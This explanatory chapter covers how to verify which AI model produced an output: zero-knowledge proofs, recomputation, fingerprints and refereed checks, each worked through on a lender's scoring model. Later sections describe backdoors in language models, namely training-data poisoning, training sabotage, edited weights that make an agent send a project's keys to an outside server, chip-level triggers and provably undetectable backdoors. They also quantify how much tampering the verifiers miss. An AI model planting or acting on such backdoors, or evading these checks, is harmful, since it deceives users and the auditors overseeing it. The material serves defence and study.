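zkCNN applied the sumcheck to image-recognition networks in 2021. Three years later, zkLLM extended the approach to language models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Solberg, it took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, on an NVIDIA A100. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a preprint, gives 388 seconds for the 7-billion-weight version of the model, with a proof of only 183 kB.

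In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated a proof of the computation of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, in less than 25 seconds. They report that their system is about 185 times as fast as ZKML, which was published a year earlier. Solberg notes that they don't state the number of tokens, which makes their result hard to compare with others.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components such as softmax. DeepProve covers every token the model generates. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 a minute when several machines share the work.

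NanoZK splits a model into layers and proves each one separately, with hashes linking the output of one layer to the input of the next. The layers can then be proved on different machines, and the proof for all twelve layers of GPT-2 would be only about 83 KB. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, and GPT-2's layers are 768 wide. The projected proving time of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 assumes a GPU 15 to 30 times faster than the processor used in the tests.

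Anthropic released FlashProve, the largest demonstration so far, in November 2026. Anthropic's researchers worked on it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve's rate is more than 5,000 times higher.

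That rate applies to batches. FlashProve takes 223 seconds to prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, so a single customer may wait minutes for a proof. By default, each proof checks only one generated token, the one that follows the text in the window. An optional mode checks every token of a reply but applies a looser rule.

Sable, which appeared in the same month, proves an entire reply, including the random choices between words and the rule for when to stop, so a server can't cut an answer short unnoticed. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. A proof for 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds.

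| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Status |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | – | – | Published 2024 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Figures from a preprint |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Published 2025 |
| NanoZK | Attention part of one layer, width 256 | One processor | 184 s | 5.8 KB | 3.4 s | Published 2026, with an extended preprint |
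| DeepProve | GPT-2, all generated tokens | – | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Published 2026 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | H100 and 24 processor cores | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB each | 17 s on 24 threads | Company paper |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 18.8 s on one core | Preprint |

The proving times do not include one-time preparation. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and Sable takes about 24 minutes to compile its programs on a new machine.

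Solberg states that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software for running the integer model, which is slower than the best ordinary software. Compared with SGLang, a fast program running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes about 90 times as long. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, another fast program, and found that proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the prompts. Sable and FlashProve therefore have roughly similar overheads, though the models and hardware differ.

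Other companies claim comparable speeds. Infobae mentions Attestable, which reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable describes its figures as alpha results, which outsiders can't yet test.

The lender's model is far smaller than any of these. Wang used EZKL, an existing tool that turns models into proofs, on one small network block of width 64. The 26 KB proof took 19.3 seconds on an ordinary processor. A block of that kind usually has tens of thousands of weights, so the lender could probably prove a decision in seconds. The time probably won't shrink in proportion to the model, though. In NanoZK, the non-attention part of a layer took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768, because the proof has a fixed number of rows and a small model leaves many of them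 empty. A delay of even a few minutes hardly matters for a loan decision sent by letter.

### The proof is about an integer model

Most models run in floating point, where results depend on the order of operations. In FP16, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. The order used on a GPU may change with the number of requests it is processing at once. The same weights and input can therefore give slightly different outputs, so F(W, x) has no single value to prove.

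Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The proof is about that version. Solberg measured how far it differs from the original Qwen2.5-32B, which uses a 16-bit format called BF16, and compared it with a common 8-bit floating-point version:

| | Original | 8-bit floating point | Sable's integer version |
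|--|--|--|--|
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 (lower is better) | 5.15 | 5.19 | 5.58 |
| Same most likely next token as the original | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| Score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher for the integer version than for the original, compared with 0.7% higher for the ordinary 8-bit version. The test scores fall much less, by 1.4 and 0.6 percentage points. But the two models prefer a different next token at about one position in seven, and one different token can change the rest of a reply. Solberg traces roughly a third of the increase in perplexity to the 8-bit numbers in one part of the attention calculation. Using 12 bits there would eliminate that third but make proving an estimated 30% to 68% slower.

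A provider therefore can't run its usual floating-point model and add a proof afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 test replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the most likely token of FlashProve's integer model at every position. Nobody had swapped the model, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would have been wrong each time. Song's preprint *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects to integer versions for this reason and proposes checking random parts of the original floating-point calculation instead.

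The provider can also run the integer version for its customers. Solberg's software for this generates text as fast as the 8-bit floating-point version for a single user, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once. It reads prompts more slowly, taking 2.7 times as long with 32 users.

The lender faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its weights have one decimal place, so multiplying them by ten loses nothing, but the applicants' values may have more decimals. For example, an applicant might have the values 0.5 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for missed payments, and have lived at the same address for eight and a half years, which gives a standardised value of 0.083. The exact score is −0.007, so the lender should decline the loan. Rounding 0.083 to 0.1 raises the score to exactly 0, which means approval. Keeping more decimals would make such cases rarer. A cleaner solution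 is for the head of risk to test and approve the integer model itself, so that the model in the proof is the approved one by definition.

### What the proof gives away

The sumcheck on the loan application was not zero-knowledge. The auditor learned from the first polynomial that income and debt together contributed 10 to the sum, and from the final check that W(3, 2) is 15 modulo 101. Each proof with new challenges gives the auditor another equation like the one for W(3, 2), and four equations are normally enough to work out all four weights.

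Sable has the same weakness on a larger scale. Every proof reveals some entries of the coded list of weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let someone recover the whole model. A busy provider could produce that many within weeks on a modest number of GPUs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Its auditors must also be able to handle large proofs. Sable can prove several requests together, but the proof reveals data from all of them, so a provider shouldn't combine requests from different customers. Solberg plans to add zero knowledge by hiding the commitments and mixing random values into the polynomials.

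FlashProve and NanoZK both hide the model's weights. FlashProve can do so for about 16 million requests before the provider has to make a new commitment. It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't hide the result itself, so someone could still use exact scores to reconstruct the lender's model. The lender would reveal much less by proving only that a score was below 0.

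The applicant's data can stay hidden from an auditor, who would receive a commitment to the data instead. The lender still sees everything on the form. Hiding the data from the party that runs the model requires other methods, such as computing on encrypted data.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The guarantee no longer depends on who has physical access to the server, because there is no attestation key to steal. The auditor has to trust mathematical assumptions instead, and these differ between systems. NanoZK's security, for example, depends on the difficulty of a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

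The auditor also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a much faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but only the Lean verifier comes with a formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Solberg tested Sable by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and by attempting specific forgeries, including some that exploit numbers wrapping around. The verifier rejected them all, but such tests can't rule out errors that nobody thought to test for.

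A valid proof, like a signature or an attestation report, doesn't show that the model is good or that the applicant told the truth. Showing how a model was trained, or that it treats groups of applicants fairly, requires proving a different claim.

Language model providers often place their own instructions, which the user may not see, before the user's question. These instructions are part of x. Sable requires the client to see all of x, because a proof about the question with the instructions is a proof of a different claim from one about the question alone. A provider that wants to keep its instructions secret can't use Sable as it stands.

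Finally, the lender can fail to produce a proof. Sable's integer model has no defined result if a number leaves its permitted range, so an honest prover has to stop when that happens. Solberg found no such case in about 3.5 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but someone who knows the weights might construct one. A dishonest lender could also claim a technical fault to avoid proving a decision. The auditor should therefore count missing proofs as well as check those it receives, and the audit rules should limit how many can be missing.

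## Checking model outputs by sampling and recomputation

The fastest full proofs for language models take roughly 40 to 90 times as long as the computation they cover. Other checks take less computation, but each either has a known chance of missing a false result or requires an extra party. An auditor can inspect a few of the model's intermediate values, run the model again, let two providers dispute a result, or compare many answers with those of a known model.

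Sampling and recomputation are well suited to catching a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model to save money, because the substitution changes nearly every part of the computation. They are much weaker against someone who changes a single weight or decision.

### The chance of catching a false result

Suppose that a fraction σ of the pieces of a computation are wrong, and the auditor checks k pieces at random. Each check lands on a correct piece with probability 1 − σ, so the chance of catching at least one wrong piece is

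1 − (1 − σ)^k

If a substituted model gets half the pieces wrong (σ = 0.5), 20 checks miss the substitution about one time in a million. If only one piece in a hundred is wrong (σ = 0.01), 100 checks catch the substitution about 63% of the time, and reducing the miss rate to one in a million takes about 1,375 checks.

An auditor can also sample whole decisions. Suppose that changing the last weight in the lender's model from 0.4 to 0.1 reverses one decision in a hundred. If the lender's log contains only "approved" or "declined", an auditor who reruns 100 decisions has a 63% chance of finding a wrong one. If the log contains exact scores, nearly every entry is wrong, and one or two checks are enough to detect the change. But if someone reversed a single decision out of 10,000 by hand, 100 checks would find it only 1% of the time with either kind of log.

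The formula holds only if the cheater can't predict which pieces the auditor will check and can't change any piece after learning which ones those are. The provider therefore has to commit to all the pieces before anyone draws the sample.

### Opening a few committed values

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* applies this idea inside a neural network. The provider runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values, and sends the top of the tree with the answer. The auditor then picks a random path from one output back to the input, passing through one neuron in each layer. (A neuron adds up weighted inputs, much as the lender's whole model does.) For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights applied to them. The auditor checks these against the commitments and repeats the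 neuron's calculation.

Picking neurons at random would work less well than following a path, because similar models differ little in their early layers. Between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't alter.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Checking is also faster, at 12 milliseconds versus 2.4 seconds, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB versus 183 kB.

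The test distinguished the two versions of Llama on every path the researchers tried. They also tried to forge intermediate values that would pass, but none did in about 3.5 million path checks on the chat version. But they acknowledge that checking one path detects a change to a single neuron with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. With N = 4,096, a 99% chance of detecting the change would take about 18,900 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 64 GB, several times the size of the model. Protecting a language model against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for this method.

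The auditor needs only the published commitment to the weights and an ordinary computer, so an applicant could run the check too. The owner may object, because each proof reveals some of the weights. The lender's model has a single layer, so one path would reveal all five numbers.

### Running the model again

An auditor who holds the weights can repeat the calculation. This is the best check for the lender's model. A laptop can rerun a million decisions in seconds, so the auditor doesn't need to sample, and with whole-number arithmetic the results must match exactly.

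Large language models are harder to check because their floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and gave 80 different replies. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can affect which parts of the model process a given token. The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference between the original and recomputed outputs to accept as innocent.

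Rerunning a model to check a reply takes fewer resources than generating the reply, because the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes about 1% of the resources needed for generating. The gain probably depends on how many requests the generating server handles at once.

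In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider records a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's final layer for every 32 tokens. The auditor recalculates the values and accepts them if they are close enough to the recorded ones. *TOPLOC* reports that this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this, saying that its single threshold for all models misses subtle changes such as quantization. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, sets the threshold from honest runs on several hardware setups. It needed only two tokens to detect that a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits.

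Fingerprints have a serious weakness for decision systems, because a provider can write any text, run the approved model over it, and record a genuine fingerprint. If a clerk typed "declined" in place of the model's answer, a fingerprint recorded for that text would still pass.

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks a provider's choice of tokens. To choose each token, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same random numbers. Suppose the approved model scores "approved" at 2.0 and "declined" at 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.4. "Approved" wins by 2.1 to 1.9, so a provider who reports "declined" is off by 0.2. Rounding can cause a gap like this when two totals are nearly equal, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average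 with that of honest runs.

When one machine running the approved model recomputed another's output, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Detecting that a model had been rounded to 4 bits took about 300 tokens, or about 1,000 with false alarms held below 1%. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because even an altered model often picks the same token as the approved one more than 95% of the time. The check therefore applies to a batch of replies, and a single reversed decision can be detected only if the approved model gave the other answer a clearly higher probability.

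In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. One company's replies were close to those of the 16-bit original, and another's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch therefore justifies further questions but doesn't prove fraud. The test used only replies generated without random word choice, so a dishonest provider could have run the full model for those requests alone.

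The auditor needs the weights, the complete prompt and, for Token-DiFR with random word choice, the seed. A model owner who rents computing from a cloud company has all of these. An independent auditor has them only if the lender provides them, and an applicant can rerun the model only if its weights are public. SVIP trains the model on a small extra task tied to a secret, which lets users check the model without its weights. A trusted intermediary has to distribute the secrets and keep replacing them, because the provider could learn them by posing as a user.

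Repeated checks also need someone willing to do the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model using strangers' computers, checked their work with TOPLOC. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones, and the computers' operators didn't know which batches would be checked. VeriLLM spreads the checking over several machines and assumes that at least one is run honestly. But most results are correct, so a lazy checker can approve everything without checking it. VeriLLM therefore makes each checker commit to its own recalculated values and reveal a random sample of them. An auditing firm that the lender pays might also be tempted to approve results without checking them.

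### Two providers and a referee

In refereed delegation, a client gives the same task to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their calculations diverge and checks only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning.

Suppose that two cloud companies score the applicant with five years at the current address, and the second uses the altered weight. Their running totals would be:

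| After adding | First company | Second company |
|--|--|--|
| Income | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Debt | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Missed payments | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Years at address | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Bias | −0.14 | +0.01 |

The referee goes straight to the fourth step and asks each company to prove that the weight it used belongs to the committed model. Only the first company can. If both had used 0.4 and one had multiplied wrongly, the referee would repeat that multiplication. In a large network, the companies send hashes of their intermediate results, and the referee repeats a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

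The referee always reaches the right result if at least one company is honest, but two companies that collude can get a false result accepted. The auditor or the applicant could act as referee without holding the whole model, but the owner has to give its weights to both companies. If the lender controls both companies, or both rent space in the same data centre, the second company adds little assurance.

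Honest companies also have to get identical numbers on different hardware. Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point additions. Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer to run on an A100 with RepOps, so two companies together would need about four times the computing of one ordinary run. RepOps works only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues compared recomputation with cryptographic proofs that need at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original run. Newer proof systems need far less, so recomputation's advantage is much smaller than it was in early 2025, though still large.

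### Comparing many answers

An outsider without the weights can test whether a service gives the same kinds of answers as the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects a set of answers from the service and a set from a trusted copy of the model. It compares the two sets using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, based on how many characters differ between answers. If answers from different sets differ significantly more than answers within each set, the service is probably running something else.

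*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an AI agent's choice of software tools. Here the statistic is the sum of the squared differences between how often the trusted model and the service choose each tool. Suppose the trusted model sends 60% of test applications to a credit bureau and 40% to a loan officer, while the service sends 50% to each. The statistic is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Two sets of 50 answers from the same model would give about 0.019 on average by chance, so 50 answers are too few to tell whether the service is running the trusted model. With 1,000 answers in each set, the average due to chance falls to about 0.001.

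Karvonen and colleagues point out that a related test needs 100 reference answers per prompt and still can't reliably detect 8-bit quantization. They also adjusted the randomness of a quantized model's outputs so that it passed a simpler test based on how improbable each answer is under the trusted model. A backdoor planted by flipping a single bit would be even harder to find, because it leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged.

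An auditor could run these tests without the operator's cooperation, and so could an owner who suspects that a licensee is serving a cheaper model. One applicant sees only one decision, but a consumer group could collect many. The lender's own model always gives the same score for the same application, so the auditor needs only one test application with the wrong score, not a statistical analysis, to show that something has changed.

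### How much cheating FlashProve-Next allows

*FlashProve-Next*, Song's November 2026 preprint, is a useful test case because it states how much cheating its guarantee allows. Its method is for customers of a closed model, who don't have the weights, hidden instructions or random seed that TOPLOC and DiFR require. The provider commits to the model and, after each reply, to the intermediate values. A hash then selects random pieces, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that each is within rounding error of the correct result.

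Song samples separately from the computations that process the prompt, generate the reply and choose tokens. If all samples came from a single pool, a provider could generate the whole reply with a model that costs less to run and still get most of the computation right. For example, with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generating the reply is only about 5% of the work.

By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in one of the first two pools is wrong, or at least half of the tokens break the rule for choosing them. Twenty samples from each pool would be too few, because the provider can retry in private until the hash gives it a lucky selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and therefore uses 105 samples per pool. Stricter thresholds cost more:

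| Smallest fraction of cheating covered | Samples in all three pools | Proving cost compared with the default |
|--|--|--|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By the same arithmetic, covering 1% would take about 21,700 samples.

A provider could therefore skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee. A provider with only one attempt would probably get caught with a much smaller share wrong. If 10% of a pool is wrong, 105 samples miss all of the errors only about once in 64,000 attempts, but a provider willing to make that many attempts in private could expect to succeed.

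Song chose the default with common ways of saving money in mind. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every piece of the computation wrong, and so does quantizing all the matrix multiplications, when Song also counts the later steps that depend on them. But Song estimates that one contrived trick could skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while making only about 4% of the computation count as wrong.

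Tampering with one particular decision is much harder to detect. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about a loan, ending with "approved", and the operator changes that word to "declined". Only 0.1% of the tokens are wrong, so checking 105 sampled tokens catches the change about 10% of the time. Song explicitly excludes this kind of small tampering from the guarantee. An auditor could always check the final word, but the operator could then change an earlier word to lead the model to decline the loan.

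*FlashProve-Next* is also at an early stage. Proving a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU, even with a smaller sample of 153 pieces. Sable took less than a quarter of that time to prove 4,096 tokens from a model about fifty times as large, although it doesn't hide the weights. Song has not finished the argument that this version of *FlashProve-Next* hides the weights.

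A lender that used a large language model could run checks that need little computation on all its decisions to detect a substituted model, and produce a full proof whenever an applicant contested a decision. When making each decision, the lender would have to commit to the inputs and the random seed, and keep them, so that it couldn't choose more convenient ones after a complaint.

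## Backdoors planted before the model is approved

Every check described so far compares either the running model with the approved one or a decision with the one the approved model would have made. If the approved model was bad from the start, these checks protect it just as they would a good one. The head of risk signs it, the server verifies the signature, and the lender can produce a valid zero-knowledge proof for every wrong decision.

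Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads each applicant's letter about the purpose of the loan and rates how convincing it is. A model with a backdoor might rate letters sensibly for years, yet give the highest rating to any letter containing a certain odd phrase, the trigger. Tests on past letters would not reveal the backdoor, because none of those letters contains the phrase.

A backdoor would be very hard to hide in the lender's five-number model. Each weight affects all applicants in the same way, so a secret rule for a few of them would need an extra weight on some fact that ordinary applications leave blank. Anyone reading the model would notice that weight. A language model has billions of weights and accepts any text, so it can hold many secret rules.

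### Four ways in

| Where the backdoor enters | Who can plant it | Would comparing the running model with the approved one reveal it? |
|--|--|--|
| Training data | Anyone whose text or records end up in the data | No |
| Training run | Staff, contractors and authors of the training code | No |
| Weights edited after training | Anyone who modifies a finished model and passes it on | Only if the lender compares it with the original developer's signed version |
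| Chip | The company that designs or makes the chip | No, if the weights are intact and only the circuits are altered |

(Bit flips in memory can also create a backdoor, but only after approval.)

### Poisoned documents

Developers of large language models take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. For a large model that would be a very large number of documents, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

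*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, usually about 20 tokens per weight. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

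With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the text.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack on the Llama model needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

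The implications for a finished product are less clear. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a backdoor that favours certain applicants might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a leading model is partly an extrapolation.

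The lender should probably worry more about its own fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. If the lender fine-tunes its letter-reading model on a few thousand past letters, a single dishonest broker could easily have supplied ten of them.

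### Sabotage of a training run

People with access to the training run can tamper with a model directly, without altering its training data. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that reports that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, but it later sued the former intern for about $1.1 million.

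As far as is publicly known, the intern disrupted training but did not plant a backdoor. Disruption is easier to notice because the model fails to improve and colleagues look for the reason. Someone with the same access who wanted to plant a backdoor would try to keep the model's ordinary results unchanged. The lender can make planting a backdoor harder by requiring a second person to approve every change to the training code and by signing each copy of the weights saved during the run.

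### Edited weights

Many companies start from a model that a stranger has modified. One popular modification, called abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed that whoever makes such a modification can add a backdoor at the same time.

In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model tried to run the attacker's instructions in all 50 tests with the trigger and behaved normally in all 50 tests without it. In the demonstration, it sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server. The experiment cost less than $50. Fifty normal results are compatible with misbehaviour on up to about 6% of ordinary prompts, so a longer test might have exposed this model.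 The company's claim that almost no current tool would notice such a backdoor is plausible, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) confined a backdoor to a part of the model that a checker might overlook. Some new language models keep a large table of learned values, look up entries that match the words in the input, and mix them into the calculation. The researchers changed only this table and the weights that connect it to the rest of the network.

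They first tried it on a small model with 14.2 million weights, which had to choose between five tools. The model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time on matching inputs without it. They then changed 0.019% of the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-sized model from Alibaba, so that the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, it complied with 47.8% of the requests in one standard test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and zero without it. The backdoor in the large model is much less reliable, but an attacker who can try several requests doesn't need one that works every time.

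In both cases the lender has a good defence, because there is an unmodified original to compare its copy with. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that detects their changes before the model loads, and any signature from the original developer would do the same if it covered the memory table as well as the ordinary layers. But people who download a modified model want the modification, so they can't expect it to match the original and have to trust whoever made the change.

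### A backdoor divided between model and chip

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, an attack by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. On an ordinary chip, this has almost no effect, and the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of triggered images. On the attacker's chip, a small added circuit detects the high values, and a second one forces the answer the attacker wants.

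The simplest version worked on every triggered image, across all four datasets and every model tested. A version that used several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Two well-known detection tools, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, did not detect the backdoor, although such tools detect the same trigger almost every time when an attacker plants it by an ordinary method. They search for inputs that make the model give a wrong answer, but this model gives the right answer until it runs on the altered chip. The added circuits enlarged the chip by about a tenth of a percent at most, which is hard to tell from normal manufacturing variation.

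The attacker has to design or make the chip and know the model's weights. That rules out most criminals, but not a contract manufacturer or a government with influence over one. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that a defence would have to inspect the finished chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

An auditor could also catch the backdoor by rerunning decisions on a different make of hardware. The model gives the right answer on an untampered chip, so a triggered decision would come out differently. A zero-knowledge proof of the wrong answer would be impossible for the same reason. Neither check works against a backdoor that is entirely in the approved weights, since every untampered chip reproduces it.

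### Why no test can find every backdoor

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In cryptography, an efficient test is one that finishes in a realistic amount of time. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

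In the black-box version, the tester can only submit queries. The backdoor requires only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of modern cryptography depends on. The trainer starts with a model without a backdoor and adds a step that checks whether the fine detail of each input contains a signature valid under the trainer's public key. If it does, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

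Suppose the lender's model reads a scanned payslip. A typical signature takes 512 bits, and a scan has millions of pixels, so someone with the secret key could fit a signature into the faintest shades of the image without visibly changing it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. If forging is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor. Capturing one triggered payslip doesn't let anyone make another, because each signature is valid only for its own document. (The four numbers in the lender's original form are far too short to hold a signature.)

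Someone who could read the whole model would see the step that checks signatures. In the white-box version of the theorem, the tester has the complete weights and the training data, and still can't tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This is a much stronger claim, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain simple models. In their main example, random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the last layer. The trainer uses genuine data and follows the normal training procedure, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers rely on for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer with a small change to the input.

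Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to general neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They assume that the trainer scrambles the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, which exists in theory but is far too slow to use on a large network. So nobody has proved that a practical backdoor in an ordinary language model with published weights is undetectable in this sense.

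The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Someone who slips 250 documents into the training data has no control over how the model learns from them and no guarantee that the result will stay hidden. Scanners can therefore be worth running even though none can find every backdoor. But the theorem means that a clean scan can't show that a model is safe if the lender has reason to distrust its trainer.

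### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, responded to their own earlier result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They showed that a lender that can't find a backdoor can sometimes avoid triggering it, if it knows something about what the right answers look like.

In a simplified example, the lender has bought a complicated scoring model from a contractor and has good reason to believe that creditworthiness follows an approximately linear rule. A model without a backdoor would give roughly the same scores as the lender's five-number formula. The contractor has planted a backdoor that adds 5 to the score when certain digits appear in the application. An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5) should score −0.14, but the application contains those digits, so the score would be +4.86.

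The lender never submits the application itself. It picks four random numbers, say (0.4, −0.6, 0.3, 0.9), and asks for two scores, one with these numbers added to the applicant's values and one with them subtracted:

- Values (0.9, −0.3, 0.5, 0.4) score +0.78.
- Values (0.1, 0.9, −0.1, −1.4) score −1.06.

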